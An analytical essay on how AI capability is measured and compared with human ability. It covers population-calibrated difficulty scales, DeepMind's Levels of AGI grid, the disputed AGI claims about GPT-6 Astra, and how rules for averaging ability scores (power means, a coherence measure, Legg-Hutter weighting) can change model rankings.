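Extrapolating from a test's sample to the whole world is a much larger step, and the models' estimates varied widely. On the TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' success rates by 9 points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. A question's level can therefore depend heavily on which model made the estimate.

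Culture also affects the results. Romero and colleagues found that the countries in TIMSS fell into two clusters. The models' estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.59 in one cluster, which includes the United States, England and Australia, and at about 0.02 in the other, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. They argue that the method fails predictably as cultural distance from the models' training data grows, rather than being "randomly brittle", and that future calibration should take context into account. Cultural distance alone does not easily explain Finland's place in the second cluster, and they suggest that the models misjudge the order in which Finnish schools teach topics. A scale meant to represent humanity needs to work in both clusters.

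The calibration does not cover sight, hearing or movement because none of the questions requires them, and it includes few very hard questions. A group of 189 people is too small to measure a success rate of one in 33,000, so the rarest levels are extrapolated from a line fitted to more ordinary questions, much as an IQ of 160 is. Many of the questions are also multiple-choice, and the formula does not correct for lucky guesses.

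Even a correct value of p would not give a model's rank among people. p is 1/133 if one person in 133 always solves a certain kind of problem and nobody else ever does, but also if everyone solves such problems once in 133 attempts. A model that solved half of them would rank below only the one person in 133 in the first case, and above everyone in the second.

### Using models to estimate people

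Romero and colleagues ask language models how well people would do, then use the answers to compare language models with people. To address the concern that this may be circular, they compare it to using the average length of a human foot as a unit for measuring people's feet and other objects. They say the choice of reference matters little, as with the metre or the Celsius degree, so long as everyone applies the scale in the same way.

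That is a good defence of the scale as a unit, but a weaker one of what the unit is supposed to mean. A ruler based on a wrong estimate of the average foot would still show which of two tables was longer, but it would be wrong about how a table compares with a typical foot. Similarly, a poorly calibrated scale can still rank two models in knowledge, but "one person in 133" is a claim about people and is false if the estimate is wrong. Errors that differ between scales would also distort the comparison between knowledge and reasoning that the calibration is meant to allow.

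Romero and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that the scales may reflect Western educational norms, and that including babies and people with cognitive decline in the world population makes "human level" easier for AI to reach. They answer the second problem by noting that, once the scale is fixed, researchers can place any group on it, such as educated adults, and compare AI with that group. They also point out that few tests publish results for each question along with details of who took it, and that testing an unbiased sample of humanity would cost far more. Ordinary human baselines are often small and poorly described too, so an estimate with a published error improves on them when that error is small, as it is on ICAR.

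### Profiles for workplace tasks

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted ADeLe's approach to help employers decide which work to give to AI. They wrote new rubrics for 18 capabilities, such as planning and remembering facts, and had two language models rate 19,535 benchmark questions. They dropped two capabilities on which the raters did not agree reliably and merged the other 16 into eight, because many questions required the same capabilities together. They then estimated each AI system's level on each of the eight from its right and wrong answers.

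They also surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work. Each chose the five activities that mattered most in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five capabilities it most needed. The average points became weights. A system's suitability for an activity, S, is a weighted average of its capabilities:

log S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

where each c is a capability on a logarithmic scale and the weights add up to 1. Across the six systems tested, memory for facts averaged 5.59 and planning 1.99. An activity that needed only those two, in equal measure, would score 3.79. If memory had 80 percent of the weight, it would score 4.87.

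The six systems, all from Google and OpenAI, had similar strengths and weaknesses. They generally scored highest for memory for facts, language and social cognition, and lowest for planning, reasoning about how to use objects, and tracking objects that are out of sight. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37.

Prunty and colleagues do not tie their levels to shares of the population or assume that level 4 in one capability equals level 4 in another. The profiles can therefore show that one system plans better than another, but not that a system is worse at planning than at language by human standards. This matters more when the suitability scores are used to compare activities than when they are used to compare systems. Adding a point to every system's planning score would raise all their suitability scores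 for a given activity equally, so it would not change which system is best. But it could change which activities look most suitable for AI, because some depend on planning more than others.

The scores were little help in deciding which system to use for which job. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second, because most activities required much the same capabilities. An employer would have made the same choice from a single overall ranking. The order changed mainly further down the list, in social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini moved ahead of several other systems.

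It is still unknown whether the scores predict success at work. Prunty and colleagues tested their method on 20 simulated systems with known capabilities and recovered the shape of their profiles with a correlation of 0.92. But they used the same formula to generate the simulated answers and to analyse them, so the test shows only that the calculation works if the formula is right. They describe the suitability scores as comparative, not as chances of success, and recommend using them to decide what to try in a pilot. They also propose giving people some of the rated questions, which would put workers and AI systems on the same scales without relying on a language model's estimates of how people would do.

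The weights are also imperfect, because people may not notice every capability they use. Employees seldom chose metacognition, perhaps because checking one's own thinking is largely automatic. An activity's score may therefore give little weight to the kind of judgement that models most clearly lacked when Epoch AI tested them on its own office work.

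## Levels-of-AGI frameworks

Scoring each ability separately doesn't settle whether a system is AGI. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing that yes-or-no question with a grid. Its rows show performance, or how well a system does tasks compared with people. Its two columns, narrow and general, show the range of tasks the system does that well. The Google DeepMind team included Shane Legg, a company co-founder who helped popularise the term AGI.

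### The grid and its thresholds

| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
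| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. But "skilled" can be defined in several ways. By Martínez's estimates, GPT-4's bar exam result was at the 90th percentile of February candidates but below the median of those who passed, so on the grid it could be either Expert or Emerging, depending on which group counts as skilled.

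The reference group also changes with every task, so few people would count as Competent across a wide range of skilled work. A good accountant is usually unskilled at chemistry and translation. Competent AGI is close to an ordinary person if the tasks are mainly things most adults can do, such as following a conversation, but far more versatile than anyone alive if they are professional skills.

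### Six principles

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. The first is that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. This excludes requirements such as consciousness or resemblance to the brain. Mark Gubrud, who used the term AGI in 1997, had asked for systems that rival the brain "in complexity and speed". A definition should also cover performance and generality. It should require cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.

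The fourth principle is that a system counts if it could do a job, even if the law prevents anyone from using it. The fifth is that tests should use realistic tasks that people value, even if those are hard to score automatically. The last is that a definition should mark stages along the way instead of a single endpoint.

*Levels of AGI* offers these principles as a common language, but *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) questions whether such accounts are as neutral as they appear. Under the fifth principle, for example, somebody has to decide which tasks people value, and a list of mostly programming tasks could put a system at a different level than a list of mostly teaching tasks.

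### How "most tasks" sets the level

A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI may be Superhuman at some tasks and Emerging at others. For example, a hypothetical system might take ten tests and have percentiles among skilled adults, from best to worst, of 99, 99, 97, 95, 92, 80, 60, 45, 20 and 5.

| Share of tests that must reach the threshold | Deciding percentile | Level |
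|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92 | Expert |
| 70% | 60 | Competent |
| 80% | 45 | Emerging |

The system is the same in every row. Under the 70 percent rule, it would still be rated Competent even if it got perfect scores on its six best tests.

Morris and colleagues decline to set the share of tasks a system must pass to reach a level. They expect it to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100, because people are inconsistent too. Yet they also write that a system can be assumed to have a level's generality if it passes most of a suitable benchmark at that level, and that testers can rule out a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. The invented system reaches the Competent threshold on seven of ten tests, so it would pass by the majority standard but probably fail by the other two.

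The share also depends on how the designers divide up the tasks. If they split the system's best test into six similar ones, the system would reach the Competent threshold on 12 of 15 tests and satisfy the 80 percent rule without having improved at anything. *Levels of AGI* describes what a good benchmark would look like, with testers continually adding new tasks, but does not supply one.

### Autonomy as a separate scale

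Morris and colleagues give autonomy its own levels because what a system can do differs from what people let it do. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 1, they use AI as a tool, such as a grammar checker, and at level 2 as a consultant that takes on substantial work when asked, such as summarising documents. AI is an equal collaborator at level 3, an expert that leads the work with human guidance at level 4, and a fully autonomous agent at level 5.

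Greater capability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it. Learner drivers, for example, will need cars they control even when cars can drive themselves anywhere. Morris and colleagues thought that autonomy level 5 would probably require at least Exceptional AGI. They gave the example of an autonomous personal assistant, which did not yet exist. In September 2026 OpenAI showed GPT-6 Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while handling other tasks, such as booking a tennis court, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Developers are evidently willing to give systems considerable autonomy before anyone has agreed on their AGI level.

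### Degrees of generality

The grid has five levels of AI performance but only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees. They propose scales for generality, autonomy, goal complexity and how much a system can affect its surroundings.

| Level | Range of tasks | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
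| G.0 | None | |
| G.1 | One task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that require different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | |

DeepMind's grid classifies both AlphaGo and a self-driving car as narrow, although driving involves many more tasks than Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel care about this difference because they want to help regulators. A specialised system may cause serious trouble in its own field, but a general one can spread problems across many fields.

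They are right about the columns, but Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given threshold, and a range already allows for degrees. The graded scale also gives up the grid's main strength, because it has no percentiles to define operating "successfully" in a domain. G.4 still depends on a majority, though of domains instead of tasks.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps the percentiles and adds a middle column for systems that are expert in some field and have broad but weaker abilities elsewhere. The new column describes the uneven abilities of 2026 models better than either of the original columns.

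### What a step means on other ladders

In July 2024 OpenAI told its staff about five stages of AI progress: chatbots, human-level problem solvers, agents that take actions, systems that aid invention, and systems that do the work of an entire organisation. Fortune (2024) pointed out that AGI is not on the list, so it is unclear which stage would count as AGI. Each stage describes a new kind of work, and AI systems need not master them in order. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is surely an example of invention, before any model had met Epoch AI's standard for ordinary office work.

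The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They rate AI on nine separate five-level scales rather than giving an overall level. The scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. Higher levels on each scale mean harder tasks, and the top level is roughly equivalent to human ability. In the first edition, the best systems were at level 3 in language and level 2 in social interaction. Separate scales avoid the "most tasks" problem, but a step in language may not be as large as a step in vision.

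Legg's scale has fewer levels. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, while full AGI could also match the achievements of exceptional people. The levels therefore differ in which people the system has to match. A famous proof does little to show that a system is a Minimal AGI, but failure at an everyday mental task counts heavily against it. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, with 65 percent as a provisional estimate. He evidently did not consider it settled that Minimal AGI had already arrived.

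Two frameworks can use the same name for different levels. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines "competent AGI" as acting effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which would count as narrow on DeepMind's grid. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) reserves its top level for systems that can improve themselves without human help, so a system that lacked this ability would not qualify even if it outperformed everyone at everything else.

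### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had supplied the chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

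Huang's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he has used the term "AGI" loosely, applying it to intelligence that covers only certain tasks and so isn't general. TechSpot reports that he had made a similar claim in March, and had also called the milestone senseless because AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web, however, reported that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gave as "systems generally smarter than humans". But Morris and colleagues quote a much more specific definition from the charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch was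 official, Brockman offered no definition and called AGI "almost this blurry thing". He guessed that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. The table lists three of those tests and three other standards.

| Standard | What it asks for | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra |
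|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model |
| Turing's imitation game | Conversation that passes for human | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something that its designers cannot account for | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No direct test, but an average of 65% against Epoch AI's employee standard |
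| *Levels of AGI* | A percentile among skilled adults on most tasks | No agreed benchmark |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) | Broad abilities of the kind language models had in 2023 | Met |

The same model earned both ARC-AGI-3 scores, the higher one with software that preserved its reasoning between requests and the lower one with ARC Prize's standard set-up. Even with the higher score, ARC Prize said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", as Information Age reports. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told the same publication that the games measure only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation.

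Other proposals call for very different evidence. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, answered Huang by citing ten varied tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed. Under their proposal, a system should complete at least eight. The Coffee Test, in which a machine makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, requires a robot. The AGI Society concluded that researchers had not directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

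The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI can build but weaker evidence that Astra is AGI.

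Astra's place on DeepMind's grid is therefore a guess. Its score of 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath suggests at least Exceptional ability in mathematics, but its 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and its results on Epoch AI's office tasks are less impressive. Astra is quite plausibly Competent or higher if a system has to reach that level on only a simple majority of tasks, but it might still be Emerging if the required share is 90 percent.

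### Incoherent, or vague only near the target

Some people conclude from such disputes that AGI is not a coherent idea. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese essay on the launch, lists four incompatible standards: economic value (OpenAI), efficient learning (François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI), a profile of cognitive abilities (DeepMind) and the acceleration of research (Anthropic). It also counts six representative evaluations of Astra, each with a different conclusion. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that differ just as much. One requires flexibility and reliability comparable to people's, while another requires every human cognitive skill at a level above that of the smartest humans.

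Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues instead that the vagueness grows only as one gets near the target. Similarly, people travelling from Edinburgh to London agree on the direction and roughly on the distance, but in the suburbs they may disagree about whether they have arrived, because one means the historic centre and another means anywhere inside the ring road. Their disagreement doesn't make London an incoherent idea. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it was still far enough from the target that it met hardly anyone's definition of AGI.

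Irving's account fits many of the definitions in use. Morris and colleagues match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition to Emerging AGI, Legg's to Competent AGI and OpenAI's to Exceptional AGI. A system that meets the highest of these standards also meets the others, so people who hold different ones agree on the direction of progress and disagree about when it reaches AGI, a dispute that enough progress would end.

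A levels framework fits less well when definitions of AGI concern different things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher quoted by Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet, and should learn better than people do from far less reading. Today's models could pass every level of DeepMind's grid and still fail that requirement, while a system that met it might start near the bottom of the grid. People who want different things from AGI could keep disagreeing however capable the systems became. This is a reason to doubt Huxiu's essay, which argues that the lack of consensus itself proves AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would end the argument.

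The vagueness of the term "AGI" did little harm while AGI was a distant research goal, but it is a serious problem in a contract. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once had terms that depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Huxiu reports that a fixed period has replaced that condition. When a journalist at the Astra briefing asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept.

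## Weighting breadth against peak performance

People who agree on all of a system's scores can still disagree about how intelligent it is, because they may combine the scores differently. An aggregation rule is the formula that turns several ability scores into one number. If two systems each score higher than the other on at least one ability, the choice of rule, like the choice of weights, can determine which one ranks higher.

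Suppose two systems take the same four tests, each marked from 0 to 100. System A scores 95, 95, 20 and 20, and system B scores 60, 60, 50 and 50.

| Rule | A | B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 95 | 60 | A |
| Arithmetic mean | 57.5 | 55 | A |
| Geometric mean | 43.6 | 54.8 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 33.0 | 54.5 | B |
| Minimum | 20 | 50 | B |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

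### The price of a weakness

All five rules are versions of the power mean:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p is an exponent that someone has to choose. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, the maximum as p becomes very large, and the minimum as p becomes very negative. A and B tie when p is about 0.81.

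The exponent p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. One extra point on a test where a system scores s raises the power mean in proportion to s^(p−1). A's strong scores are 4.75 times its weak ones, so a point on a weak test is worth 4.75^(1−p) points on a strong test. That is 1 point under the arithmetic mean (p = 1), 4.75 under the geometric mean (p = 0) and about 23 under the harmonic mean (p = −1). If p is above 1, an extra point raises A's mean more on a strong test than on a weak one.

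The choice of average can also reverse the ranking of real models. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) lists the results of four models on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2 to 56.5 on the arithmetic mean but loses by 39.7 to 42.3 on the geometric mean. The reversal is due entirely to a test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 percent and Claude 36.2 percent. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads on both means. An average that heavily penalizes low scores can therefore make a ranking depend on a single benchmark.

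Strict rules also need a better scale. Adding 300 points to every score would leave the differences between A and B unchanged but put A ahead on the geometric mean, 355.5 to 355.0. The geometric mean makes sense only on a ratio scale, and neither IQ nor the Epoch Capabilities Index is one.

### Fourati's coherence measure

Fourati objects to the ordinary average because strengths can hide complete failures. In people, reasoning depends on working memory, and learning depends on long-term memory. In complex machines, the weakest component often limits the whole. Fourati concludes that a general intelligence should be at least adequate in every essential ability. But the strictest rule, which scores a system by its worst ability, gives no credit for improvement in any other ability.

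Instead of choosing one exponent, Fourati averages the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

coherence = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The table applies this to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models. GPT-5's ordinary average is 58 percent with the scores Fourati used and 57 percent with those in the later version of the definition.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
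|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 loses so much because it scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. The table shows 16 percent only because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks to keep the calculation from breaking down. Using one hundredth instead would give 39 percent. The coherence measure depends much less on this choice and would still give GPT-5 about 22 percent with a true zero.

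Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent overall and still be badly impaired because it had no long-term memory storage. The next table compares such a system, which has full marks in the other nine domains, with one that scores 40 percent in all ten. It counts the first system's score for memory storage as a true zero.

| Rule | Nine full marks and a zero | 40 percent in everything |
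|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 100% | 40% |
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 40% |
| Coherence measure | 36% | 40% |
| Geometric mean, harmonic mean or minimum | 0% | 40% |

Few employers would choose the second system, but the coherence measure ranks it slightly higher.

The measure also changes sharply when a score rises from zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would rise only from 58 to 61 percent, but its coherence would rise from 24 to about 55. Fourati suggests that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can bring disproportionate gains, but this jump follows from the formula and was not observed in any model. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics, and in reading and writing, without any long-term memory storage, so that weakness did not hold back every other ability.

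Testers can also create zeros by dividing an ability more finely. When Fourati recalculates GPT-5's domain scores as weighted geometric means of narrower skills, its score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 percent to 19, and its score for auditory processing falls from 60 percent to about 1. Fourati concludes that even 24 percent is an upper bound on the model's general competence. But the same method would bring most people close to zero in some domain. A person who cannot keep a beat, for example, would fail the rhythm part of auditory processing.

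As outside support, Fourati points out that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak evidence because a benchmark's designers decide how hard it is, and the same model would have scored higher on easier puzzles.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. The comparison works only for some abilities, since a car needs its fuel pump to run but not its radio. An aggregation rule that treats all ten domains alike cannot distinguish essential abilities from inessential ones.

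### Weighting by simplicity

Fourati and Hendrycks and colleagues all give the ten domains equal weight, though Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula that supplies the weights itself. As Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, summarise it, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, calls their paper the best case he knows of for "universal intelligence". The formula is

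Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything the agent can act in and receive rewards from, such as a game. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate.

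Weighting environments this way keeps the total weight finite, whereas equal weights would add up to infinity because there are infinitely many environments. It also follows Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and doesn't require anyone to decide whether law matters more than chemistry.

However, the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the reference machine that runs it. Suppose that on one machine a maze takes 10 bits and a card game takes 13. The maze has eight times the weight, so an agent that masters only the maze ranks above one that masters only the card game. On another machine, with built-in instructions for shuffling and dealing, the card game might take only 7 bits. It would then have eight times the maze's weight, and the agents' ranking would reverse. For any two machines, there is a limit to how much the lengths can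 differ, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million, and no machine is obviously the right one.

The weights also don't reflect human priorities. An environment that rewards an agent for continuing a simple repeating pattern needs a very short program, while a realistic hospital ward would need an enormously long one and so receive almost no weight. This is deliberate, because the definition is meant to apply to any kind of mind. But Joseph Chen, following Carnap, asks that a scientific definition of intelligence still fit most of the cases in which people already use the word. A formula that could rank an agent good at continuing patterns above a good doctor does badly by that standard. It also can't be used to compare real models directly, because no procedure can calculate K for every environment.

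### Weighting by economic value

Another approach bases the weights on what people pay for. OpenAI's charter does this when it refers to "economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

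Weighting each ability by the wages people earn from it avoids the iPhone problem, because the result measures how well a system does many kinds of work. But wages change. Suppose the work behind A's two strong tests accounts for 60 percent of all wages, which puts A ahead of B by 65 to 56. If AI then makes that work so cheap that total pay for it halves, its share of wages falls to 43 percent and A falls behind by 52 to 54. Neither system has changed, and A's own usefulness may have caused the fall in pay. An economist could use such an average to measure how well AI does the work that people currently pay for, but it is a poor way to track ability over decades.

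### Whether a general intelligence may have gaps

Disputes about AGI often depend on an unstated rule for combining a system's abilities in different areas into one rating. Demis Hassabis objects to the term "PhD intelligences" on the grounds that a general intelligence would have to perform at that level in every area. His objection is close to the minimum rule, which rates a system by its weakest area, so that one serious gap disqualifies it however strong it is elsewhere.

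Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reject that standard in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, and argue that current language models already have general intelligence. In an article for their university, Erika Johnson quotes the lead author, philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, as saying that AGI need not know everything or solve every problem, because "no individual human can do that". Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of evidence. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They consider the first two tiers sufficient and say that models have reached them. They also reject profit as a standard because it is a possible result of intelligence, not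 part of it.

Their argument rules out a strict minimum. In another comment at Daily Nous, David Duffy compares models that cannot recall earlier conversations to people with neurological deficits such as Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. He does not think such a deficit stops a person from being generally intelligent. A strict minimum would assign a score of zero to a person who could form no new memories.

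Still, an inability to learn is a more serious gap than a missing skill. A person who knows no chemistry can usually learn some, but a system that cannot retain anything new cannot fill its gaps by practising. The comment's starting definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", does not distinguish between these gaps, and neither does the minimum.

The choice of tasks is also open to dispute. Daniel Story points out at Daily Nous that the definition refers to what humans can do, yet Chen and colleagues dismiss the demand for a body as anthropocentric bias. Leaving an ability off the list gives it a weight of zero, so the choice needs a justification. Chen and colleagues argue that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. That is a good reason to leave out movement, but not memory or judgement.

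Other critics object to the scores themselves. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that benchmark results are weak evidence of how a system copes with unfamiliar situations. They cite a study in which language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but stayed confident when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, while people became more cautious. Their point about judgement has held up better than their claim that models struggle with long tasks, which is much less convincing now that GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish a week's software work.

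Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that statistical prediction, a known mechanism, is enough to explain what models do, so there is no need to infer intelligence from their behavior. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that there is still no detailed account of how models' abilities emerged. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues at Daily Nous that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. If Vannacci's or Maudlin's objection succeeds, it counts against every aggregation rule, because all of them start from performance. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, instead questions the idea of a single verdict. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of abilities, so a model may have it in one sense and not in another.

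Ethan Mollick's phrase "Jagged AGI" is compatible with both answers. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Mollick applied it to models that were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to find out where the models could help. In November 2026, Mollick defined AGI as matching most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there.

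The word "most" appears to allow for gaps, but Mollick is concerned about gaps inside tasks. He asked the model to launch a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and planned a service that would tell equipment salespeople about building projects before they went out to bid. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped the experiment before learning whether the model could run the business, and he doubted that it could do so consistently on its own. The model's work would score highly on an average over the parts of the job, even if the business failed because one part was missing. He calls this phase of AI exciting but wonders, "a bit anxiously", how long it will last.

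### Jobs that need every skill and jobs that need one

The structure of a job often determines which rule is right. Suppose each of the four test scores is the chance of succeeding at one step, and the steps are independent. If a job needs all four, A finishes it 3.6 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2) and B 9 percent of the time. Ranking systems by this chance always gives the same order as the geometric mean. If the scores are instead the number of items each stage of a production line can handle per hour, the slowest stage limits the output, so the minimum is the right rule. According to a summary of Mollick (2025), *The Shape of AI* describes a similar bottleneck, in which a very capable model cannot automate a whole workflow because it fails at one critical sub-task.

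The ordinary average is right when the four tests stand for separate kinds of request that arrive equally often. A would then complete 57.5 percent of requests and B 55 percent. But a manager who can tell the kinds apart could use both systems, and sending each request to the better one would complete 72.5 percent.

People can fill gaps as well. Suppose a person who would score 60 on every test takes over wherever a system would do worse. A's scores become 95, 95, 60 and 60, and B's become 60 throughout, so A with help dominates B with help. Strict rules therefore suit systems that have to work alone, but they underrate jagged systems that work with people. Mollick suspects he could make a real attempt at the business if someone spent a few hours a week filling the model's gaps.

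Peak performance matters most when one success is enough. If A and B each attempt all four steps once, A fails at all of them about once in 625 tries and B once in 25. Mathematical discovery is an example, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is just as valuable if the model that helped find it writes dull web pages. Failed attempts also matter little when someone can recognise success. A system with a 1 percent chance of finding a proof would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts, and a proof checker could pick it out, whereas no comparable checker exists for business plans.

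An attacker also needs only one attack to succeed, but that attack may take several skills. The "Pandemic AI" of Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, has to produce a pathogen as well as engineer it. A suitable rule would score a system on each possible attack by the weakest skill the attack requires, then take the highest of those scores. If some attack needs only A's two strong skills, A scores 95 and B scores 60. If every attack combines one of A's strong skills with one of its weak ones, A scores 20 and B scores 50. Human accomplices could supply the skill A lacks, so an evaluator also has to consider who might be helping A before treating a score of 20 as reassuring.

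## Whether many-dimensional intelligence rules out superintelligence

Some writers dismiss superintelligence as a myth. They argue that if intelligence consists of many abilities with no agreed way to combine them, nothing can be simply "smarter than humans". They make a logical claim about what "smarter" can mean and an engineering claim about what anyone can build, and the engineering claim is much harder to refute.

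### The line from the mouse to Einstein

They attack the picture of intelligence as a line. In *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a graph from his lectures. He says everyday life suggests a scale with the "village idiot" at the bottom and Einstein at the top. His own scale places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and continues far to the right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar line in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

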